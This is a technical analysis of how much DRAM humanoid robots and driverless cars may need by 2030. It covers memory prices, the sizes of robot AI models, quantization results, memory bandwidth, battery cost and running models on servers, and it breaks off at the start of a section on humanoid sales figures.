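In autumn 2025, 200GB of DRAM would have cost 4% of the price of a $20,000 robot. Now it would cost a fifth of that price, or a quarter of the price of a $16,000 robot. Memory's share of the manufacturer's own costs would be higher still, because the sale price also has to cover transport, warranty repairs and any profit. At $20 per gigabyte, Tesla saves $960 on every AI5 chip by fitting 96GB instead of 144GB, and $1,440 on every AI6. If it made a million robots a year with one AI6 each, it would save about $1.4 billion a year.

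These prices are unlikely to fall soon enough to help the first large production runs. TrendForce expects general-purpose DRAM to rise another 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and by smaller amounts in each quarter after that. Compounded, these increases would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year earlier, and 200GB would then cost between $4,300 and $5,200. Counterpoint is a little more optimistic and expects prices to settle around the middle of 2027.

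For an industrial robot, though, even $4,000 of memory might be worth buying. Going from 96GB to 200GB adds $2,080, or a little over a dollar a day if the robot lasts five years. A factory owner would gladly pay that for a robot that could do noticeably more jobs or needed human help less often. In a humanoid that sells for $100,000, 200GB would account for only 4% of the price. So cost is a good argument against putting 200GB in a cheap home robot, but a much weaker one for an expensive industrial robot. Supply is the more serious obstacle for industrial robots, because a manufacturer that can get only half the memory it wants can't put 200GB in every robot, whatever it is willing to pay.

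The phone market has already split in this way. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) reports figures from the research firm Omdia showing that memory made up 59% of the component cost of phones under $400 in the first quarter of 2026. Omdia expects sales of those phones to shrink, while shipments of phones above $400 grow by 5.7% this year. A humanoid also needs motors, gears, hands and a battery, so memory will make up a smaller share of its cost than of a cheap phone's. But higher memory prices would still hit the cheapest robots hardest, and many robots will have to be cheap if they are to sell in the tens of millions.

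### How other robot makers are responding

No other large robot maker seems to have announced a cut like Tesla's, and most have less memory to cut. The 19GB in Counterpoint's average humanoid costs about $380 at $20 per gigabyte, and even the 39GB it expects in 2030 would cost under $800. Manufacturers using that much memory can absorb higher prices more easily than Tesla can, but the prices also discourage them from moving towards the 200GB or more that Micron projects.

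Some are seeking long-term supply contracts, as 박 reported, mainly for the guaranteed volume. These contracts can also protect buyers from the worst price rises. 蘇 reports that the price of some server memory rose less than the market average in the fourth quarter because long-term contracts kept it within an agreed range.

A contract on Micron's terms is a big risk for a young robot company. A company that hoped to sell 50,000 robots with 96GB each would have to commit to paying for 4.8 million gigabytes of DRAM, worth about $96 million at late-2026 prices, before it knew whether the robots would sell. At 200GB each, the commitment would be $200 million. Designing the robot to use less memory would reduce the company's losses if it sold poorly.

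Chinese robot makers may soon have another DRAM supplier. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6, the type Tesla has chosen for AI6, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). A fourth supplier could make LPDDR easier to find, but CXMT has not made it cheap yet. Its gross margin of 87% matches the one Micron reported for its September quarter.

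## What would fill 200GB inside a robot

At late-2026 prices, a robot maker will pay for 200GB of DRAM only if the robot's software makes good use of it. Micron hasn't published a memory budget for a robot, but outsiders can estimate one because many developers publish the sizes of their AI models for robots, and several research groups have measured how much memory these models use while running.

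On robot computers such as Nvidia's Jetson series, the main processor shares one pool of DRAM with the graphics processor (GPU), which runs the neural networks. The networks, the camera images, the map of the room and the operating system all have to fit in that pool.

### The model that moves the robot

A neural network consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The memory they need is their number multiplied by the size of each one. Researchers usually work with 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each, so a billion parameters fill 2GB.

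The vision-language-action models that control today's robots are small compared with the models behind chatbots. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, released π0.5 in April 2025. The model has 3.4 billion parameters, which should take up 6.7GB, and measurements come close to that. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) recorded a peak of 7.6GB, including the working memory the model uses during a calculation. *Faster-WAM* (2026) gives 7.1GB. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which used its own software to run the model, needed 6.2GB of GPU memory, plus a little under 1GB for the surrounding program.

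Nguyen and colleagues ran ten other robot models on the same software. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoids, took 6.6GB of GPU memory, and the largest of the eleven, OpenVLA-OFT, took about 16GB on an Apple computer. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs in less than 1GB.

Newer models are somewhat larger. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, combines a language model of four billion parameters with an "action expert" of 860 million that generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Together they need 9.7GB. Helix, which the American humanoid maker Figure announced in February 2025, has about seven billion parameters and needs 14GB. In June 2025, Google released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version of its robot model that runs without a network connection, but gave no parameter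 count.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T N1.7 | About 3 billion | 6.6GB |
| π0.5 | 3.4 billion | 6.2GB to 7.6GB |
| π0.7 | 4.9 billion | 9.7GB (weights only) |
| Helix | About 7 billion | 14GB (weights only) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Over 7 billion | 16GB to 17GB |

Physical Intelligence's models grew by about 45% in the year between π0.5 and π0.7. If they kept growing at that rate, the 2030 model would have about 21 billion parameters and need 43GB at 16 bits per parameter. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but even at this rate the action model would need far less than 200GB.

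Some research models for driving are larger. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) estimates that one, ORION, needs about 45GB at its peak and another about 13GB. A car that also kept a full copy of ORION in a backup computer would use about 90GB, so a Level 4 car with 200GB must run either much larger models or a lot of other software.

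### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Developers can shrink a model by quantization, rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so π0.5's weights would fit in 1.7GB if all of them were stored in 4 bits. But rounding makes each weight slightly wrong, and the errors could together make the robot miss a grasp, so researchers test the compressed model on the same tasks as the original.

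Bukhari and colleagues did this with four robot models in more than 180,000 attempts. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects, and LIBERO-plus, a harder version that moves the camera, changes the lighting or rewords the instruction. With plain rounding to 4 bits, π0.5 did as well as before on both, and its peak memory fell from 7.6GB to less than 4GB. The drop was smaller than three-quarters because the team left the action expert at 16 bits and the working memory didn't shrink.

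Three of the four models showed no clear loss when rounded to 4 bits. The fourth, UniVLA, lost two percentage points on the harder tasks with plain rounding and 4.3 with a more elaborate method. None of the four had a measurable loss at 8 bits. Two teams tested GR00T N1.7 separately. *FoldQuantVLA* (2026) reports a loss of 0.9 points after rounding both the weights and the intermediate results to 4 bits. Nguyen and colleagues counted 190 successes in 200 attempts with 4-bit weights, against 196 at 16 bits, a difference that could be due to chance.

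The losses grow quickly below 4 bits. *AGQ* (2026) gives OpenVLA-OFT's success rate as 96.9% at 16 bits, 96.1% at 4 bits and 91.5% at 3 bits. The rate fell to between 63.5% and 70.5% at an average of about 2.5 bits, even with the paper's own method.

Developers can go lower if they plan for it in training. BitVLA's weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and the whole model needs 1.4GB on a GPU. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on an 8GB Jetson, where it completed all 200 attempts at one group of LIBERO tasks. On longer tasks it succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 89% for GR00T N1.7.

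Simulated tests may make quantization look safer than it is. In *Don't Lose the Future*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed a six-billion-parameter model called Fast-WAM to 4 bits and tested it on a real robot arm that had to put objects in a box, place a bowl on a shelf and stack boxes. The 16-bit model succeeded 52% of the time and their compressed version 47%, a difference that could be due to chance with 25 trials per task. QuaRot, a 4-bit method that other researchers developed for language models, had lowered Fast-WAM's success rate by only 0.2 points on the standard LIBERO simulation, but the model compressed with it succeeded only 17% of the time on the real arm.

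| Model and test | Success at 16 bits | Success at 4 bits | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.5% | 96.9% | Bukhari and colleagues |
| π0.5, LIBERO-plus | 86.6% | 86.9% | Bukhari and colleagues |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-plus | 52.5% | 50.5% | Bukhari and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 95.8% | 94.9% | *FoldQuantVLA* |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO | 96.9% | 96.1% | *AGQ* |
| Fast-WAM, LIBERO-plus | 77.6% | 76.4% | Guo and colleagues |
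| Fast-WAM, real arm | 52% | 47% | Guo and colleagues |

A robot maker short of memory could therefore use 4-bit weights for many models, if it chose the quantization method carefully and tested the result on real robots. A more cautious maker could use 8-bit weights and still halve the memory they take up.

### Models that predict what will happen

Some robot models predict how the scene will change before they choose a movement. Researchers call them world action models and usually build them on video generators, which are much larger than the language models inside π0.5 or GR00T.

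*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion parameters, whose weights take 28GB at 16 bits. Its developers tested it on a two-armed mobile robot, in places and with objects not in its training data. On average it got 62.2% of the way through its tasks, compared with 27.4% for the better of two ordinary vision-language-action models, which had trained on the same recordings and thousands of hours of other robot data. If that advantage holds up in commercial robots, manufacturers will have a good reason to buy more memory. So far, though, DreamZero has run on data-center GPUs.

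A robot can also use a separate model for prediction. π0.7 can take pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later as an optional input. Physical Intelligence trained a second network to produce these pictures, starting from an image model with 14 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that network would need almost three times as much memory as π0.7.

Measurements of how much memory these models need vary widely, partly because research teams keep different parts loaded. Guo and colleagues measured 14GB for Fast-WAM at 16 bits, while *Faster-WAM* reports that the same model did not fit on a GPU with almost 26GB. Guo and colleagues processed the written instruction in advance, so they didn't need to keep the network that reads it in memory, as *Faster-WAM* did. A factory robot that repeats one job could also process its instruction in advance, but a home robot that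 takes new requests all day would have to keep the text network in DRAM or reload it from NAND each time. *Faster-WAM*'s own model needs 23GB with everything loaded, and two others in its comparison, LingBot-VA and Motus, need more than 30GB each.

Guo and colleagues' 4-bit version of Fast-WAM needs 3.2GB for its weights, down from 12GB, and the whole model's peak memory use is 6GB, down from 14GB.

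The example on an actual robot that uses the most memory is a drone, whose system peaked at 105GB. *DiffWAM* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs a large video model on the drone's 128GB Jetson AGX Thor computer. Given one camera image and an instruction such as "Circle around the white pillar", the model starts to predict the next five seconds of footage. It stops long before it has produced any pictures, and a much smaller network computes the flight path from the unfinished calculation.

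Stopping early saves time but not memory, because nearly all of the model still has to be loaded. Zhu and colleagues' fastest version cut the calculation from 3.8 seconds to 1.1 seconds but used as much memory as the slower one. Their two smaller drones had 16GB each and relied on a remote server for the same job.

This partly supports Micron's projection, because a research team used more than 80% of the 128GB on board a robot with no hands and a fairly narrow task. But the team ran everything at 16 bits. If 4-bit compression saved as much as it did with Fast-WAM, peak memory use would fall to about 45GB.

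### Remembering what the robot has seen

The models in a robot are mostly transformers, which turn text and images into short units called tokens and compare each new token with earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the computer stores two lists of numbers for every token in each layer of the network, a "key" and a "value". This store is the KV cache, and its size is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per value

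The 2 stands for the key and the value. KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. A network with 32 layers, eight KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 131KB, per token. 100,000 tokens need 13GB.

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) counts 768 image tokens each time π0, the predecessor of π0.5, processes its camera images. A robot that kept that many every second would accumulate 100,000 tokens in a little over two minutes. In a network like the one above, its cache alone would fill 200GB after 33 minutes.

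Today's robot models keep far less. π0.5 processes 968 tokens at a time. These would take about 127MB in the example network, and the computer replaces them when the next images arrive. Fast-WAM's cache takes 204MB, or 56MB after Guo and colleagues compressed it. π0.7 can use six earlier images from each camera, taken a second apart, but it reduces them to the same number of tokens as a single image.

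DreamZero's design allows a longer visual history in the cache, though its developers have not tested it on tasks that depend on memory. Physical Intelligence says its models can now perform tasks lasting more than ten minutes by combining short-term and long-term memory. A robot doesn't need to keep every image to remember where it left the keys, since a written note of a dozen tokens would be enough. The KV cache has the widest range of any item in the budget, from a tenth of a gigabyte to more than any robot could carry, depending on how much detail developers want the robot to retain.

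### Cameras, maps and speech

A 1080p colour image has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at three bytes each, or about 6.2MB. Eight cameras taking 30 images a second produce about 1.5GB every second. The computer needs to hold this data only until the software has used it, which normally takes a fraction of a second. It also shrinks the images before the model processes them. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested accept images between 224 and 512 pixels on each side, and an image at 224 pixels takes about a fortieth of the memory of the 1080p original.

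Storing ten seconds of uncompressed video from all eight cameras, perhaps to investigate a fall, would take 15GB. A video encoder can compress the recording greatly before it goes into NAND, so there is little reason to keep that much in DRAM.

Gasgoo expects humanoids to map homes, factories and warehouses as they move around. Such a map can be fairly small. Suppose a robot divides a flat of 100 square metres with 2.5-metre ceilings into cubes two centimetres wide and stores eight bytes for each. The map would have about 31 million cubes and take up 250MB. A warehouse of 10,000 square metres, mapped to a height of five metres, would need 50GB at the same level of detail. But the robot needs only the part around it in DRAM and can read the rest from NAND as it walks.

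Speech recognition takes a few gigabytes. The largest version of OpenAI's widely used Whisper model has about 1.5 billion parameters and needs 3GB at 16 bits per parameter. The language model that interprets a request and plans the steps could be almost any size. One with four billion parameters takes 2GB at 4 bits, while one with 70 billion takes 35GB at 4 bits and 140GB at 16. Conversation is the easiest part to move to a remote server, because a person can wait a second for an answer.

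These jobs can share a model. Nvidia designed Cosmos 3 Edge to interpret images, reason about them, predict what will happen and generate actions. Its four billion parameters take up 8GB at 16 bits each. A robot that used one model for all these jobs would need much less memory than one with a separate network for each, though the separate networks might do each job better.

### The operating system and backup copies

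Nguyen and colleagues' 8GB Jetson was using about 2GB before they started the robot model. A complete humanoid also runs balance control, logging, safety checks, and drivers for its motors and sensors, so 4GB to 8GB seems a reasonable allowance.

Unoptimised software can use a lot more memory. Nvidia reports that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots, along with an industrial supplier, cut their memory use by up to 15GB by changing their software, which let them replace a 64GB Jetson with the 32GB version. Companies have little reason to do this work when memory is cheap, so a prototype's memory can be a poor guide to what the mass-produced robot needs.

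A robot that had to keep working after a computer failure would need a second computer with copies of the same networks, which would nearly double the DRAM it needed. If it only had to put down what it was holding and stop safely, a small model would probably be enough, and one the size of BitVLA would add less than 2GB.

### Memory in the robot computers on sale

Nvidia's Jetson modules are among the most widely used robot computers. The largest, the T5000, has 128GB of memory. Nvidia began selling it in August 2025 as part of the Jetson Thor generation. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) describes Thor as a computer for generative AI models and many kinds of sensor at once. Companies developing robots with Thor include 1X, Boston Dynamics and Amazon Robotics. Nvidia's specifications list 64GB for the smaller T4000. The developer kits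 for the previous generation, Orin, have 8GB or 64GB.

| Jetson module | DRAM | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orin Nano | 4GB or 8GB | On sale |
| Orin NX | 8GB or 16GB | On sale |
| AGX Orin | 32GB or 64GB | On sale |
| T2000 | 16GB | Early 2027 |
| T3000 | 32GB | Early 2027 |
| T4000 | 64GB | On sale |
| T5000 | 128GB | On sale |

None of these modules has 200GB, although a robot with two T5000s would have 256GB. Nvidia's newest modules have less memory. Nvidia says the T3000 runs language models and vision-language-action models about as fast as the T5000 with a quarter of the memory, and recommends it to reduce costs while memory prices are high. The speed claim can only be true for models that fit into 32GB, but nearly all the robot models measured above do.

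The T3000 is therefore evidence that Nvidia expects many robots to manage with 32GB in 2027. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because Nvidia is partly responding to the same shortage that led Tesla to cut its chips to 96GB and 144GB. Developers who want to run something like DiffWAM can still buy the T5000.

### Three totals

The total for the items above varies widely between robots. The budgets below use measured figures where they exist and round-number assumptions elsewhere. For models with no measured peak memory use, they add 1GB to 3GB of working memory to the weights.

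| Item | Robot of today | Middle case | 200GB case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action model | 7.5GB (3.4 billion parameters, 16 bits) | 8GB (7 billion, 8 bits) | 31GB (14 billion, 16 bits) |
| Prediction model | None | 17GB (14 billion, 8 bits) | 105GB (as in DiffWAM, 16 bits) |
| Language and speech | 5GB | 18GB | 18GB |
| KV cache | 1GB | 13GB (100,000 tokens) | 26GB (200,000 tokens) |
| Camera buffers | 1.5GB | 3GB | 3GB |
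| Maps and task notes | 0.5GB | 3GB | 3GB |
| Operating system and control | 4GB | 8GB | 8GB |
| Backup model | None | 4GB | 8GB |
| **Total** | **19.5GB** | **74GB** | **202GB** |

Today's robot has an action model like π0.5, a small language model and a speech recogniser. Its memory total is very close to Counterpoint's estimate of 19GB for the current average humanoid. The match is partly luck, because several of the smaller entries are guesses, but it suggests that the budget doesn't omit any large use of memory.

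The middle case adds a prediction model the size of DreamZero, a language model of 30 billion parameters at 4 bits, and a longer memory. Language and speech use the most DRAM, slightly more than the prediction model. This robot would need 74GB in total, almost twice what Counterpoint expects for the average humanoid in 2030, but that would still fit on one of Tesla's 96GB chips.

The 200GB case depends most on the assumption that the robot keeps a very large video model on board at 16 bits. That model takes up more than half of the total. If 4-bit compression reduced the model's peak memory use to 45GB, the robot would need 142GB. Compressing the action model to 4 bits as well would reduce the total to about 121GB.

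The middle robot could reach Micron's figure in other ways. If its language model had 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, the total would be 199GB, but at 4 bits it would be only 94GB. The robot would also reach 200GB if it kept about 23 minutes of camera images in an uncompressed KV cache. Compressing the cache to 4 bits would shrink it to just over a quarter of its size.

All these ways of reaching 200GB depend on developers leaving something large uncompressed. They are more likely to do so when memory is cheap, because compression takes engineering time and can make a robot less reliable. At $4 per gigabyte, the price in autumn 2025, going from 121GB to 202GB would add about $320 to a robot's cost. At $20, it would add about $1,600. Robots are therefore more likely to carry the 200GB Micron projects if the shortage ends and DRAM becomes much cheaper.

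## Memory speed, power and the option of computing outside the robot

Even if a robot maker could afford 200GB of DRAM, the robot's processor might not be able to read it fast enough for the robot to benefit. A processor has to fetch a network's weights from memory before it can calculate with them, and an ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. The model writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so the processor has to read the whole model again for every token.

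### How much a robot can read in a tenth of a second

Jetson Thor's memory delivers 273GB a second, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Hands-on Blackwell for Robotics*. At that speed, reading 200GB takes 0.73 seconds. A controller that acts ten times a second can read at most 27GB per step. The action model in the 200GB budget above has 28GB of weights, so it would be slightly too big to read in full at each step. To read all 200GB at every step, the robot would need 2,000GB a second, more than seven times what Thor offers.

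A robot with 200GB of DRAM would probably have faster memory than a single Thor module. Two Thor modules with 128GB each could together read 546GB a second, but they would still need 0.47 seconds to read all 256GB.

Musk cut Optimus's memory on the grounds that bandwidth would run out before capacity. His reasoning is therefore sound for one dense model that has to run many times a second. Nvidia made a similar choice with the 32GB T3000. It kept the bandwidth at 273GB a second, so the processor can read the whole memory in 0.12 seconds.

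A processor handles camera images faster than it writes new tokens, because it can process several hundred image tokens together while reading the weights once. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* calculates that π0 needs at least 53 milliseconds per call on Thor. Half of that goes to the action expert, which has only 300 million of the model's 2.7 billion parameters. The expert takes ten steps to refine random noise into movements, and the processor has to read the expert's weights again at each step.

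### Speeds measured on robot computers

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 robot models on Thor and found that a call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. Parameter count explained only 9% of the variation, and the number of repeated steps mattered far more.

The slowest model, VLA-0, is only slightly larger than GR00T N1.7 but took 53 times as long, because it writes its movements out as 208 tokens. Its 3.75 billion parameters fill 7.5GB, which Thor needs 27 milliseconds to read. Doing that 208 times takes 5.7 seconds, so reading weights probably accounts for most of the 6.3 seconds. (The true share is somewhat lower, because the part of the model that encodes images runs only once.)

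*Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) tested MolmoAct-7B, a model that generates reasoning before actions, on Thor and the older Orin. Generating tokens, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth, took about 75% of the time. Thor has five times Orin's computing power but ran the model only 1.4 times as fast, which is close to the ratio of their bandwidths. Both computers were at least 200 times too slow for ten updates a second.

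The same team simulated models with up to 100 billion parameters. The larger ones ran at well under ten updates a second, even with memory eight times as fast as Thor's. These models generate long sequences before acting, so designs that generate shorter ones would run faster.

Software also greatly affects speed. In *VLA-ULAP*, Cao, Oi and colleagues (2026) cite 458 milliseconds for an unoptimized π0.5 on Thor. Bukhari and colleagues measured 126 milliseconds after compiling the model, which combines its many small operations into a faster program. Xu and colleagues reached 44 milliseconds with specialized software and 4-bit weights. The test conditions differed a little, but a tenfold range on the same computer suggests that many robots have not yet reached the speed limit set by their memory.

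After this optimization, each refinement step took only 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as Thor needs to read the weights, so faster memory would now help. But it would not speed up preparing the camera images on the main processor, which took up 39% of GR00T N1.7's fastest call.

Storing weights in fewer bits should also reduce the time needed to read them, but this depends on the software. In Bukhari and colleagues' tests on Thor, 4-bit versions of π0.5 ran 13% to 40% slower than the original. Their software had to do extra work to use the compressed weights, and it left the action expert, the part most delayed by memory reads, at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues' software calculated directly with the compressed numbers, and the lower precision made π0.5 run 1.6 times as fast. With such software, a robot maker can compress a model to gain speed as well as save money, which is another reason to expect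 robots to need less than 200GB.

### Ways to use memory without reading it all at every step

Most robot models return a block of movements from each call. π0.5 can return 50, which last 2.5 seconds in a simulator that carries out 20 a second. Longer blocks take little extra time to calculate, because the processor reads the same weights however many movements the block contains. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* estimates that increasing the block from 50 movements to 250 makes a call take 11% longer on a data-center GPU.

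Xu and colleagues found that 10 of the 19 configurations they tested could produce movements as fast as the simulator used them. But a robot that completes all 50 movements before looking again relies on images up to 2.5 seconds old, which may be fine for picking up a mug but not for avoiding a child who runs past.

Another solution is to combine a large, slow planner with a small, fast controller, as Figure's Helix does. Its seven-billion-parameter model interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, while an 80-million-parameter controller adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* estimates that splitting π0 in this way would raise its rate on Thor from 19 updates a second to 28, if the language part ran five times a second.

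A much larger planner would need to limit how much memory it reads. If a controller reads 10GB of weights ten times a second, it uses 100GB a second of Thor's bandwidth and leaves 173GB a second for the planner. A dense planner of 140GB would then need 0.8 seconds for each token, or 16 seconds to write a 20-token instruction.

A mixture-of-experts model would be much faster. It splits parts of the network into many "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. At 8 bits per weight, such a model would fill 117GB, but the processor would read only about 5GB per token. With 173GB a second available, it could generate the same 20 tokens in 0.6 seconds.

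The saving is smaller for images. Hundreds of image tokens arrive at once and together use nearly all the experts, so the processor has to read most of the model for each new set of pictures, which would take another 0.7 seconds. If memory were the only limit, this planner could process the images and write an instruction in about 1.3 seconds while the controller kept running. That is quick enough for deciding which cupboard to open next, though too slow for catching a falling cup.

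A robot can also keep rarely used networks in DRAM, such as those for a second language or an uncommon task. They take up capacity but use hardly any bandwidth.

A long visual memory, by contrast, must be read in full on every call, because the model compares each new image with everything in its KV cache. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* estimates that remembering 1,000 earlier moments would bring π0's total memory to only 18GB but slow each call on Thor to 0.77 seconds. With 10,000 moments, π0 would need 137GB, too much for Thor, and each call would take 0.82 seconds even on Nvidia's B100 data-center GPU. A robot is therefore unlikely to reach 200GB by keeping 23 minutes of uncompressed images in its cache, unless the model can search the cache without reading all of it.

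### What DRAM takes from the battery

In a 2023 brief about laptop memory, Micron gave the energy use of its LPDDR5X as 4 picojoules per bit, or about 9W at Thor's full bandwidth. Micron's *The role of low-power (LP) memory in data center workloads*, from 2025, implies about 19W at the same bandwidth, based on a server test in which LPDDR5X used an estimated 19.9W while moving 293GB a second.

Tesla's first Optimus prototype, shown in 2022, had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. A robot that used up a battery of that size in five hours would draw 460W on average. Memory running at full speed throughout would use 2% to 4% of the energy, equivalent to 6 to 12 minutes of working time. The rest of the computer uses much more. Bukhari and colleagues' measurements imply that the whole Thor module drew about 91W while running π0.5 at top speed. Over the five hours, that would use as much energy as about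 an hour of working time.

Storing data takes much less power than reading it. According to Micron's 2023 brief, a 16Gb chip draws 140 milliamps when the processor reads from it and 7 milliamps when idle. The hundred chips needed for 200GB would use about 0.7W when idle. Going from 96GB to 200GB at the same bandwidth would therefore add only about 0.4W.

The battery is less of a reason to avoid a large memory than the comparison with cars suggested, but it is a strong reason to avoid a very fast memory. Reading 2,000GB a second, enough to read all 200GB ten times, would use 64W even at Micron's lower figure, or 14% of the robot's power. Processing-in-memory chips like Samsung's could reduce this.

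### Running the large models elsewhere

Most models that could make good use of 200GB are slow, and slow models are the easiest to run outside the robot. An extra tenth of a second for the reply to arrive matters little when a planner already needs 1.3 seconds to produce an instruction. Gasgoo argues that a distant server is too slow for fine hand movements, which is a good reason to keep the controller on board, but the controller can be a small model.

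A faster server can even make up for the network delay. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* compares π0 on Thor with the same model on a B100:

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Delay before the robot gets its movements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Thor in the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100 server nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 server nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 server nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a distant data center | 4G and a slow internet route | 273 ms |

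These are calculated best cases for a server with no other robots waiting. *PhyAI* (2026) points out that a shared server adds queueing and transmission time, and that the robot still has to capture images and start its motors wherever the model runs.

An experiment with a real robot found a much smaller advantage. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a navigation model that its developers ran both on Thor and on a remote server. The server took 196 milliseconds on average, including transmission, and Thor took 204. But the server's delay varied more and sometimes rose sharply, so the developers considered Thor more reliable for jobs such as following a moving target.

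Designers can hide some of the delay by having the robot carry out one block of movements while it waits for the next. This lets the server deliver blocks more often, but each block is still based on an old image. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) notes that the scene may have changed between when the camera captured it and when the robot acts on the cloud's response.

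Cao and colleagues tried to solve this with a small predictor that runs on the robot. It has about seven million parameters, roughly 1/400 as many as GR00T N1.7, and is trained on examples of the same tasks. The robot alternates between this predictor and a large model on a server. The team tested the method in two simulated tasks with moving obstacles, using π0.5 as the large model with a delay of three control steps. Letting the predictor make at least half the decisions, with more recent information than the delayed model had, raised success from 77.5% to 88.5% in one task and from 50% to 65.5% in the other.

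Cao and colleagues also tested a real arm that put a ping-pong ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup. The predictor reduced calls to GR00T by about 70%, and the arm succeeded in 143 of 150 attempts, with no measured loss compared with GR00T alone. The predictor's weights would fit in about 15 megabytes. But they had trained it on 80 demonstrations of each task, so the result is little evidence of how a home robot would handle a request it wasn't trained for.

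Dividing a single model between the robot and a server works less well. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* considers running π0's language part on a server and its action expert on Thor. The robot would have to download the KV cache for every call, which would take 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. In most cases, running everything on the robot would be faster.

### Lost connections, privacy and current practice

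For robots that handle objects, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends doing only some of the computing on board. Task reasoning and learning can often happen remotely, but the robot itself must control its movements, check commands before carrying them out and respond when a reply doesn't arrive. None of these local jobs needs a very large model if the robot is allowed to stop and wait. If it has to keep working without a connection, it also needs its planner on board.

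A factory can install a server and a good wireless network beside its robots, and a lost connection may only stop work briefly. A robot outdoors or in a basement has less reliable coverage. Even with a connection, shared services can fail when many machines need them at once. Waymo's robotaxis drive using onboard computers but sometimes need remote confirmation in unclear situations. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, so many cars sent requests that replies came late and some cars blocked the road.

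Home robots also pose a privacy problem because their cameras capture bedrooms, documents and visitors. Xu and colleagues cite the need to keep private images inside the building as one reason to run models on the robot. A server in the house would also solve this, but few owners will want to buy and maintain one. Some buyers do accept a remote connection. 1X offers Neo buyers the option of having an employee steer the robot through chores it can't yet do alone, and that employee sees the home through its cameras.

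Sending data off the robot also uses energy. Cao and colleagues cite measurements showing that sending one image over Wi-Fi takes hundreds of millijoules. Sending ten a second would therefore take several watts, which is comparable to the power the DRAM uses but much less than the 91W Thor used when running π0.5.

Robot makers currently use both approaches. Figure runs Helix on the robot, and several humanoid makers are building on Thor. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 relies on servers for its most capable models, according to Vishwanathan and colleagues. They consider this good enough for demonstrations but far from practical for robots that must react quickly and work independently. Results published six months later by Cao and colleagues suggest that a server can work for some quick tasks if the robot has even a very small model of its own.

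### How servers share memory

Moving a model to a server moves its memory demand there, but robots can then share one copy of the weights. For example, 20 factory robots might each need a 140GB planner and a 13GB KV cache. Storing both on every robot would take 153GB each, or 3,060GB in total. A server would need one copy of the planner and 20 caches, because each robot has its own history. That is 400GB, or 20GB per robot. At $20 per gigabyte, the memory would cost $8,000 instead of about $61,000, though the factory would also have to pay for the server's processors and the network.

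Sharing also saves bandwidth, since a server can read the weights once and process tokens for several robots together. How many robots it can serve depends on when they are busy. Twenty robots on the same shift may all need it at once, whereas home robots in different time zones would spread their requests over the day. A small onboard predictor that reduces calls by 70%, as in the experiment with the real arm, would let the same server handle about three times as many robots.

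HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so if the server used HBM, the saving in wafer capacity would be smaller than the saving in gigabytes. The 20GB per robot would then take about as much capacity as 60GB of LPDDR, which is still less than half of what an onboard planner and cache would need. Micron could sell the memory either way, but it would count sales of server memory as data-center revenue rather than robot demand.

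## How much of the world's DRAM robots and driverless cars could take by 2030

According to published forecasts, humanoid robots and driverless cars together will take less than 1% of the world's DRAM in 2030, even if each carries the 200GB that Micron expects. Robot makers still sell only tens of thousands of humanoids a year. Physical AI could become an important source of demand by the end of the decade, as Mehrotra predicts, only if sales of robots and driverless cars grow much faster than most analysts expect, or if the term includes cars with human drivers.

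### Humanoid sales in 2025 and 2026

Market research firms disagree about how many humanoids were sold in 2025. Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000. IDC put the total at nearly 18,000, according to Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026).

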